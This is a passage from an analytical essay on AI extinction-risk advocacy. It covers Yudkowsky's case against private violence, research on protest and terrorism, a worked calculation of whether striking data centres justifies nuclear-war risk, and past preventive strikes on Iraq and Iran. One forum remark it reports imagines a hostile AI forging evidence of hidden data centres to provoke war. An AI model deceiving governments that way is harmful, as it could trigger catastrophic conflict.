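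Critics can accuse campaigners of incitement without showing that the campaigners' arguments logically justify violence. If campaigners tell millions of people that a handful of executives will soon kill their children, an unstable person may eventually attack one of those executives, even if every campaigner has begged people not to. Some critics call such speech "stochastic terrorism", meaning that it makes an attack more likely without telling anyone in particular to commit one.

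Neither charge affects whether the extinction argument is true. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* mocks the idea that a danger cannot exist if someone might use it to argue for violence. Yudkowsky adds that many people in 1945 expected the spread of nuclear weapons to end in a war that would kill their families. They worked for international controls. They did not attack uranium mine owners to prove they were sincere, because that would not have stopped the spread.

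### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky relies partly on his distinction between predictable state force and private outbursts, but the essay mostly argues that private violence could not achieve its aim:

1. An attack affects one place, whereas a ban has to hold everywhere.
2. Companies are replaceable. If one collapsed, others would buy the chips it had been going to buy, and Nvidia would go on selling every chip it could make.
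3. People are replaceable too. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he leads, Yudkowsky expects that Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If a researcher died before making a discovery, another would make a similar one a few months later.
4. Partial success saves nobody. Stopping one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5% of AI research would only mean that everyone died slightly later.
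5. Violence frightens the public and politicians, whose support a ban needs.

On this view, only law can prevent extinction, because only law can apply to everyone. Yudkowsky compares private violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which would not help however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that believing in extinction risk implies violence, because a person can think that AI companies will probably kill everyone and still see that attacking an executive would not prevent it. It is a weaker answer to the charge of incitement, since someone with psychosis may not be reasoning about chip supply.

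Some accelerationists taunted advocates for not resorting to violence, both before and after the attack on Altman's house. Yudkowsky also tells young readers that these taunts show who would gain from violence, because people who thought it would really slow AI down would be afraid to provoke it. He may be right about some of them, but others were probably just trying to show that advocates don't believe their own estimates of the risk.

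One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that this distinction matches the one between states and private individuals. In the English Civil War, he argued, Parliament fought Charles I to defend rules that the king was breaking. He added that people with no legal recourse can be expected to defend themselves, and that nobody should hope sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The Civil War example does not support that conclusion, because Parliament was an old institution with an army, public procedures and a rival claim to govern, all of which a man with a firebomb lacks. Still, the comment shows that the essay did not persuade everyone who takes the danger seriously.

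### Whether it rests only on futility

Yudkowsky deliberately sets moral appeals aside. He writes that some good people would accept them but others would not, and that "It would not work" answers everybody. That argument makes sense for reaching someone already considering violence, but it would be alarming as the only reason not to commit murder, because it would stop applying as soon as someone thought violence might work.

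Believers could dispute his claim that slightly more time is worthless, especially if they think a delay of a year or two would be very valuable. An attacker also may not expect to stop AI alone. The document in the San Francisco case reportedly said that anyone who urges others to kill should lead by example, which suggests its writer hoped for followers. Pointing out that Altman is replaceable does not rebut that reasoning. The fifth step, about losing public support, is a better answer, but it depends on evidence about how people react.

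Yudkowsky has another reason to reject violence. When people asked online whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he denied having said so and referred them to his 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. There he argues that human brains evolved to find noble reasons for seizing power, so anyone who concludes that murder would serve the common good should distrust that conclusion and keep to the rule against murder. This is stronger than the argument from futility because it applies even when the calculation seems to favour killing. Many moral philosophers would go further and say that murder would be wrong even for a being who never made mistakes. After the attack on Altman, other advocates said more bluntly that trying to murder him was evil for the same reasons that murder usually is.

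The 2008 argument also applies to governments, since presidents and generals can deceive themselves too. Yudkowsky can reply that a treaty provides for warnings and requires several governments to justify themselves to one another. But MIRI's draft treaty lets any one member attack on its own judgement, so it protects less against self-deception than his distinction between lawful and private force suggests.

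### What the campaign groups ask of their members

PauseAI keeps its protests lawful. Stop AI accepts that its members may break the law by blocking doors and be arrested for it, but it is committed to nonviolence.

Stop AI expelled one of its own founders in November 2025. By its account, he had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The group told the police it feared he might try to harm people who work on superintelligence, and OpenAI temporarily locked down its San Francisco offices. Critics can fairly cite this as a case in which an activist close to the centre of the movement reportedly gave up on peaceful methods. It also shows that the group was willing to report a founder and warn the people it campaigns against.

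Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, writing that he hoped it "might dissuade the next person". The New Yorker had just run a critical profile of him, and The Next Web describes his post as a call to de-escalate anti-AI rhetoric. Yudkowsky says movement leaders already ask their followers to behave, as they should, but cannot succeed every time because some fraction of any population is mentally ill. He thinks it would be foolish to let a possible madman decide what people may say about a danger to everyone. He agrees that society should penalise factions that seem to profit from violence, since otherwise leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But he argues that if the penalty is too large, a faction's opponents gain by provoking an attack. He compares this to police who dislike a march and let looters join it.

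He is right that a rule against saying anything that could disturb an unstable person would forbid most serious warnings, including those about nuclear war and climate change. But campaigners can say that AI will probably kill everyone without presenting particular executives as murderers, and they can explain in the same speech why attacking those executives would not help. Yudkowsky gives such an explanation in his essay, though he is also harsh about the founders of AI companies.

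### Whether violent movements succeed

Yudkowsky writes that statistics show nonviolent movements to be more successful, especially in countries with working police, but he gives no figures. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26% of the violent ones. But the campaigns differed from the start. People may turn to violence where peaceful protest is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Both success rates have since fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

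Mass uprisings against dictators are a poor comparison for an attack on a company in a democracy. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) offers a somewhat closer one. He examined 28 groups that the American government listed as terrorist organisations. Together they achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or about 7%, and groups that mainly attacked civilians consistently failed. Abrahms thinks the public judges attackers' aims by their methods, so when a group kills civilians, people conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it says it wants. Americans who learn about AI risk from a firebombing might draw a similar conclusion about people who want a treaty.

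Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. To separate the effect of violence from its causes, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. But Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) found that support for liberal policies rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot, so violence does not always cause a backlash.

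The experimental evidence is less clear than Yudkowsky's summary. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined studies in which people read news reports of violent or peaceful protests and then rated the cause. Reading about peaceful protest raised support by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person past about 60% of the comparison group. Reading about violence lowered support by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.19 to +0.12, so it may have had no effect. On these figures, violent protest misses out on the support that peaceful protest would have gained, but the evidence that it reduces existing support is weak.

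In online experiments about climate and animal rights, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a movement's moderate faction more when another faction used extreme tactics. The effect depends on contrast, so people have to see the two factions as separate. Many critics of extinction-risk advocates deny any such difference between campaigners and attackers, which makes the benefit less likely here. Any benefit would also come only after someone had been attacked or threatened, and opinion surveys don't measure that harm.

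Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised other doubts. One pointed out that successful violent movements write the histories and can hide or excuse what they did. Another mentioned the Weathermen, an American group that planted bombs in the 1970s, some of whose members later held desirable university posts. But the group wanted a revolution and did not get one, so its members' careers are weak evidence of whether the bombs worked. A reader who had reviewed the research on protest put the chance that violent protest doesn't work at 80%, but the chance that it backfires at only 40%. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Yudkowsky's claim that private violence won't bring about a ban is well supported, while his claim that it harms the cause is plausible but less certain.

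### Whether apocalyptic belief predicts violence

Believing that the world will soon end does not make most people violent. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults said that humanity is living in the end times, which comes to about 100 million people, and very few of them attack anyone. But many of them expect God to end the world, which no attack could prevent. The fear of AI is different because people who hold it blame identifiable people, who can be found and attacked.

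Opposition to abortion is a closer comparison. Tens of millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a child, and they know which clinics perform it. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, has counted 11 murders, 42 bombings and some 200 arsons since 1977. Nearly everyone who holds the belief is peaceful, but a very small minority has done serious harm.

The same arithmetic could apply to AI. Suppose five million people come to believe that AI companies will kill them, and one in a million of these believers attacks someone each year:

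$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5\ \text{attacks a year}$$

Both numbers are invented, but they show how each side can be partly right. Knowing that someone holds the belief would barely help police judge whether that person is dangerous. But five attacks a year would terrify the industry, and there might have been fewer if fewer people had held the belief. Some attackers might have found another cause, particularly if they were mentally ill, and one criminal case can't show how often that would happen.

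Violence against technologists is also older than the current alarm about AI. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people between 1978 and 1995 because he thought industrial society was destroying human freedom. In his book *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath traces anti-technology extremism to several movements, including insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Most of these movements hate technology for what it does to freedom or nature, and would hate even a perfectly safe AI. An exception that should worry extinction-risk advocates is a Mexican eco-extremist group that sent a parcel bomb in 2011, injuring two professors at a technical university. The group's statement warned, among other things, of self-copying nanomachines consuming life on Earth. Bostrom had used the same disaster as his example in 2002, but to argue for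 action by states.

Studies of apocalyptic religious groups suggest that violence depends on other conditions besides the belief. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected a final war, but it also had a leader whom members obeyed absolutely and a history of killing its opponents. The religious scholar Catherine Wessinger compared several such groups and found that some turned violent under pressure from outsiders or from failures within, and others because they believed they had to fight to bring the new age about. This research starts from groups that became notorious, so it cannot show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. PauseAI campaigns publicly and appeals to legislators, so it doesn't look much like Aum Shinrikyo, but a lonely reader of its forum might accept its account of the danger without adopting its discipline.

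Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who planned or committed terrorism alone or nearly alone. About a third had a history of mental illness, so it deserves attention but does not explain lone attackers in general. A diagnosis also does not rule out a political motive, and Moreno-Gama may have been both psychotic and sincerely afraid of AI. In nearly two thirds of the cases, the person had told family or friends beforehand what they intended to do. Campaign groups can therefore watch their forums for people who start to talk about violence, argue with them early, and call the police when argument fails, as Stop AI did. This is more practical than softening their estimates of the risk. "Ambiguous" messages are harder to handle, because a moderator who reports every one will drive away frightened people who might have listened.

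## Whether the danger justifies a risk of nuclear war

An airstrike on a data centre in Russia or China might start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks governments should accept that risk, while some people who also fear extinction from AI think accepting it would be insane. Much of their disagreement is about five numbers.

### Counting the deaths

- *p* is the chance that an AI project, left alone, kills everyone.
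- *r* is the share of that chance that a strike removes.
- *N* is the number of people in the world.
- *q* is the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war.
- *M* is the number of people who would die in the war.

Counting only deaths, a strike is worth the risk when it prevents more of them on average than it causes:

$$p \times r \times N > q \times M \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{q \times M}{r \times N}$$

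Take a population of 8.2 billion, a strike that removes half the danger, a 5% chance of nuclear war, and 5 billion deaths if war comes. Nobody has measured *r* or *q*, so these values are only illustrative, and 5 billion is near the top of the published estimates for *M*. They give:

$$p > \frac{0.05 \times 5}{0.5 \times 8.2} \approx 6\%$$

On average, the strike causes 250 million deaths. It saves 410 million lives if *p* is 10%, but only 41 million if *p* is 1%. Some well-informed people put *p* at 10% and others at 1%, so they can agree about everything else and still disagree about whether the strike is justified.

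Changing the other inputs moves the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | The sum favours a strike when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| *q* is 1% | 1.2% |
| *q* is 50% | 61% |
| *q* is 100% | No possible value |
| *M* is 2.5 billion | 3% |
| *M* is 360 million | 0.4% |
| *r* is 10% | 30% |

When *q* is 100%, the case resembles the one Yudkowsky described in 2023, in which Russia would certainly respond with nuclear weapons. If that meant all-out war, a strike that removed half the danger would cause more deaths than it prevented, however dangerous the project was. A strike that removed all the danger would prevent more deaths than it caused only if *p* were above 61%. Yudkowsky's estimate is that high, but most researchers' estimates are not.

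Published estimates of the risk from AI cannot be used directly as *p*. Experts' median estimate for extinction is around 5%, but they give higher figures for catastrophe in general, which includes a permanent loss of control. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% for their model for this reason. The example favours a strike at 15% but not at 5%. But many people might survive a loss of control, so anyone who uses 15% for *p* should also assume fewer deaths than *N*.

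The estimates also cover AI as a whole, whereas a strike hits one project. A person could put the overall risk at 50% and still think a particular data centre adds very little to it. Yudkowsky would probably answer that one open violation could cause the whole ban to collapse. That is a fair reason to use a higher *p*, but *r* must then measure how much a strike would help save the ban.

The two sides can easily argue past each other. One example is an exchange under a copy of the *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. A user called justsaying thought Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone almost certain of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the risk below 20%. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that even a 15% risk should make people drastically more scared of AI than of nuclear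 war. justsaying asked for his estimates of *q* and *r*, but Bensinger did not give any.

With the other inputs as above, a 15% risk favours a strike only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 12%. Bensinger's comparison of the two dangers is therefore not enough to decide whether a strike is justified.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The figure of 5 billion comes from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who modelled a war in which 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. In the model, the explosions kill about 360 million people. Soot from the burning cities rises too high for rain to wash it out and blocks sunlight for years. Harvests fail, and by the end of the second year 5.3 billion people have no food. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) gives the study's full range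 as 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough to eat, depending on how much soot the war produces and how societies respond.

Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, and they did not model adaptations such as greenhouses or cold-tolerant crops. Both choices raise their estimate of deaths. But they also used the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion in the countries they covered, which lowers it. If the same share of today's population died, the toll would be about 6.5 billion.

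*Extinction of the human species* contrasts these estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce much less soot and spread less of it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their scientists' judgement, but accepts that some of their criticism is sound.

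The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), written by a committee set up at the request of Congress, did not settle the question. It found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosions to the effects on society. It proposed 2,000 warheads as a plausible baseline for a large war, less than half the number used to reach the 5 billion figure. A war with China might involve fewer still, since China has far fewer warheads than Russia. But in the model that Xia and colleagues used, 500 warheads on cities could leave 2.5 billion people without food.

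Whether nuclear war would cause a global famine matters most to someone who puts *p* at a few per cent. If *p* is 2%, the example supports a strike if only the explosions kill people, but counts against one if billions starve. Scientists' doubts about such a famine therefore strengthen the case for risking nuclear war.

### How likely a strike is to start a nuclear war

Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor and, in 2007, on a suspected Syrian reactor did not lead to a wider war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and a forum user pointed out that nobody was proposing to bomb nuclear-armed Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

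More recent attacks have hit nuclear powers. In May 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, and Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons. The next month Ukrainian drones damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that a conventional strike on a nuclear power does not make nuclear war nearly certain. They are weaker evidence about how China would respond to an American attack on a project its leaders considered vital to the country's future.

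A government that had lost a data centre would also have little to gain from a nuclear reply. In Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, the prize that would justify a first nuclear strike rises as the chance of disarming the enemy falls. If war does 100 units of harm, the attack itself adds one, and the chance of disarming the enemy is one in ten, the prize must exceed 910 units. No data centre is worth nine times the harm of a nuclear war. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the formula covers only deliberate decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo because he thought war had already begun.

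Another reason for restraint is what Ross describes as "self-assured destruction", the idea that a country that launched a successful nuclear attack would still suffer from the resulting cold and famine. If leaders believe this, a high *M* lowers *q*, though they might not consider famine while missiles were landing.

### Nuclear risks that states already accept

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that governments run some risk of nuclear war for much smaller stakes than human survival. The forum user RobertM gave the example of Western aid to Ukraine. The aid may have slightly raised the chance of a nuclear war, but many people think discouraging future invasions was worth the risk. Devin Kalish mentioned Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Letting an invader keep one small country would be less terrible than a global nuclear war, yet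 NATO's supporters accept some risk of such a war to deter invasions.

The Cold War has more extreme examples. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and he ran that risk to remove Soviet missiles from the island. *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

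These examples show that refusing any nuclear risk would rule out much ordinary foreign policy. But they do not show that the risks were wise, partly because few people would be left to discuss Kennedy's gamble if it had failed. The United States decided not to attack China, which tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have coexisted as nuclear powers since.

NATO's promise also differs from a promise to bomb data centres because it applies only once an invader crosses a border that everyone knows, whereas a data centre might break a limit that its government never accepted. According to justsaying, repeatedly bombing China over one of its government's central goals would be far riskier than aiding Ukraine, which added only a small risk. That seems right about the size of *q*, but it doesn't refute the general argument. If some nuclear risk is acceptable to protect Estonia, some must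 be acceptable to prevent extinction, provided that the strike would help.

### The case against nuclear brinkmanship

*Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (titotal, 2023) is the forum's fullest case against the proposal. The post grants that the policy may make sense for someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, but is written for readers who think the risk is much lower.

In the post's hypothetical scenario, Xi Jinping has become convinced that AI is an imminent danger. He gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centres in Silicon Valley. The post puts the chance that the Americans comply at under 1%. They would suspect a bluff and expect further ultimatums if they gave way. They might also hide their data centres and speed up AI research in the hope of developing a defence against nuclear weapons. When the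 six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

RobertM replied that this misses the purpose of the treaty, which is to stop large training runs, not to extract one concession after another. He thought that if the major powers had signed such a treaty, officials elsewhere would be much more likely to see that this was not ordinary power politics. Another user, Daniel_Eth, expected governments to threaten force only after milder measures had failed.

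In response, titotal compared two treaties that are identical except that one allows strikes on nuclear-armed countries. Their results differ only if a nuclear-armed country starts building, in which case the treaty that allows strikes leads back to the ultimatum. The comparison isolates the effect of allowing strikes well, but it leaves out countries that never start building because they fear a strike.

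The effect of a threat can go into the sum. Suppose it persuades a country to stop four times out of five, and the coalition strikes in the remaining case. The chance of nuclear war falls from 5% to 1%, and the policy removes 90% of the danger instead of half:

$$p > \frac{0.01 \times 5}{0.9 \times 8.2} \approx 0.7\%$$

If the threat works less than 1% of the time, the threshold stays at about 6%, and it rises if the threat makes the other country race. A policy may also lead to more than one strike. Five strikes during a thirty-year ban, each with a 5% risk of nuclear war, would create a 23% chance of at least one such war. People who agree about a single strike are therefore judging very different policies if some picture a threat that works and others picture a series of bombings.

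Titotal also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options, such as spending trillions on alignment research or cutting a defiant country off from chips and the internet. The user Larks answered, as Yudkowsky does, that all law ultimately rests on force. David Mathers, another user, objected that this reasoning would justify state violence against any threat.

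The calculation should count only the danger a strike would remove beyond what milder measures would. If sanctions alone would remove 30% of the danger and adding a strike would raise that to 50%, the strike adds only 20 percentage points, and the threshold rises from 6% to 15%.

The post also raises a moral objection. Suppose Uganda builds an AI to find a cure for a disease that is killing many of its people, and foreigners bomb the site under a treaty Uganda never signed. RobertM replied that nobody may force others to play Russian roulette for the sake of an unrelated benefit. That is a strong answer if the project carries a risk like 10%, but the sum would favour bombing at a much lower risk. Uganda has no nuclear weapons, so *q* might be 1 in 10,000, which would be low enough to favour bombing a project with a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept that without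 first asking whether Uganda would agree to an inspection.

### Whether anyone should act on such a sum

After reading Yudkowsky's article, David Mathers wrote that it was time to heed warnings against "naive utilitarianism", by which he meant doing something that sounds crazy because a quick calculation favours it. He added that people who know their estimate is far from other experts' should be cautious about extreme action, even after adjusting it for the disagreement, because otherwise the most alarmed will act when most experts think they should not. He thought it less objectionable to recommend such action to governments, which also hear from experts with less extreme views.

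Bensinger agreed with the warning but thought the policy was sound, and said that support for treaties "with teeth" did not excuse every extreme-sounding idea. Kalish argued that a less naive approach can favour the threat, because the value of a promise like NATO's depends on keeping it even when doing so looks too harmful in a particular case. Both replies have some merit, but a rule against acting on clever calculations exists because people make mistakes in them, and it is unusually easy to make mistakes when calculating whether the danger justifies risking nuclear war.

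In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe estimates of existential risk from AI as speculation that passes for measurement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives one reason for the uncertainty. Extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

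In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities can still be useful for policy. They also let others track who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to publish estimates but a weaker reason to base a bombing on them, because a forecaster's record on AI progress is weak evidence of how well they can predict extinction.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 40%. The average is 8.8%, which favours a strike in the example, but there is an 80% chance that the strike would be a mistake. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, makes a similar point about estimates that multiply several very uncertain steps. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. Someone this uncertain about the risk might do better to gather more evidence than to act on the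 average, if there is time.

**False alarms.** The sum assumes that the project exists and is what it seems. If intelligence agencies are right only half the time, *p* falls by half, while an attack on an innocent site is about as likely to start a war as an attack on a real one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq did not have. On the forum, titotal suggested that a hostile AI could cause such a mistake by faking evidence of hidden data centres in Russia. RobertM and Daniel_Eth thought an AI able to outwit all of humanity would hardly need to do this. They are probably right about superintelligence, but a much weaker system could forge documents, and so could a government that wanted its rivals to fight.

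If future lives count, extinction is far worse than a nuclear war. According to *Extinction of the human species*, such a war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, so most of the people who might live later would still have a chance to. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the threshold falls from 6% to about one in 20 million, so almost any suspicious data centre would qualify as a target.

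That result depends on nuclear war doing no lasting damage. If one nuclear war in a hundred led to extinction or permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the threshold would be about 0.1%. That is still much lower than 6%, but a negligible suspicion would no longer justify a strike. A person who cares mainly about the distant future therefore needs to estimate how well civilisation would recover, which is at least as hard as estimating *p*.

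### What could narrow the disagreement

Estimates differ most for *p* and *q*. Serious estimates of *p* run from below 1% to nearly 100%, and *q* depends on the country and could vary just as much. Estimates of *M* differ by a factor of about twenty, and *r* depends on whether a strike would stop a project for long.

Research will probably improve the estimate of *M* first. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027, and the National Academies have recommended that American agencies support systematic comparisons of the competing models. The results could move the threshold by several percentage points, which would not change Yudkowsky's mind but might change the mind of someone who puts *p* at 3%.

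Better evidence on *q* would have to come from governments. American and Chinese officials could tell each other how they would respond to an attack on a data centre, though each side has a reason to exaggerate. War games can show how a crisis might escalate, but players who know that nobody will die may act differently from leaders in a real crisis.

Evidence about *p* would also affect *q*. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence of it, which makes a preventive war less likely. A government that dismisses the danger would also see an attack on its data centre as plain aggression. Even titotal thought a threat might work if an AI had already killed millions of people, because both sides would then regard large data centres as weapons. But Yudkowsky does not expect such a warning to come in time.

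## Whether strikes would stop an AI project

Whether a strike is worth a risk of nuclear war depends partly on *r*, the share of the danger that the strike removes. Nobody has attacked a data centre to stop dangerous AI, so the best evidence about *r* comes from attacks on weapons programmes, mostly nuclear ones. Yudkowsky cites Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

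### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad in less than two minutes. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the attack had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Yudkowsky and prominent American officials have said that it probably kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons by the time of its war over Kuwait.

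The political scientist Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, disputes the view that bombing Iraq's Osiraq reactor was a success. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA thought the reactor could make 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Iraq could have had enough for a bomb in under eight months by the Israeli figure, or in five years by the CIA's. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods some 1,200 times without being noticed, at a site where French technicians worked every day. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

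After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and eventually put him in charge of a secret weapons programme. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere.

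Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, thinks the raid helped by forcing Iraq onto a slower route. He attributes Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 to enrichment problems that it would have avoided by using the reactor. Kenneth Pollack, who once worked on the US National Security Council, argues that the delay was just long enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had still not worked out how to design and deliver a bomb in 1991, so they would not have had one whichever material they used.

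The raid probably doesn't explain all of the programme's growth. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Reiter himself says the Iranian revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb. But the two camps largely agree that Israel closed one route, Iraq then spent far more on another, and the programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Fields thinks Iraq could otherwise have had a nuclear capability by the mid-to-late 1990s. A government planning a strike on an AI project can't count on its rival making a similar mistake.

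### Desert Fox and Stuxnet

In December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed about 100 Iraqi targets over four days in Operation Desert Fox. They hit missile factories, air defences, command centres and Republican Guard barracks. American officials estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by a year or two. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so there was none for the strikes to delay.

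The operation may have worked better than its critics expected. According to Thomas Ricks's book *Fiasco* (2006), David Kay, who led the first American search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, came to think that Iraq's weapons programmes had withered after the bombing. But the inspectors had left just before the bombing began, and Iraq did not let them back for nearly four years. Without them, American and British intelligence agencies relied on old information and unreliable informants, and convinced themselves that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes when it had given them up.

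Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is closer to the covert sabotage that supporters of MAIM have in mind. It damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. American officials reportedly thought the sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, because Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010.

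By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, but it might have installed them without the sabotage, so this is weak evidence that the sabotage made Iran try harder. The best argument for covert sabotage is that the worm killed nobody and did not start a war, but even the higher estimate of the delay it caused is two years.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. President Trump said the United States had "totally obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at months, though the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called that assessment "low-confidence". Estimates in other American and Israeli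 intelligence reports ranged from one or two years to "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran’s Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (2025).

In May 2026, the Reuters reporters Slattery, Landay and Banco described American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear bomb. Before the 2025 strikes, analysts thought it could do so within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the strikes added about six months.

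The strikes gained little because Iran probably still had its uranium. Before the strikes it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the material was probably in underground sites too deep for American munitions to reach. The delay may be longer than estimated, because Israel also killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks their deaths make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

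A diplomatic agreement in 2015 had achieved a comparable delay, adding an estimated nine or ten months to Iran's breakout time. That estimate covered only the time needed to make the uranium for a bomb, so the two cases aren't exactly alike. But under the agreement Iran also shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and let inspectors in.

After the bombing, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, could no longer monitor much of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA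 to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites, and that in the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly to keep it from getting a nuclear bomb. Slattery and colleagues found that two months of fighting had not changed the intelligence estimate, in part because American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets.

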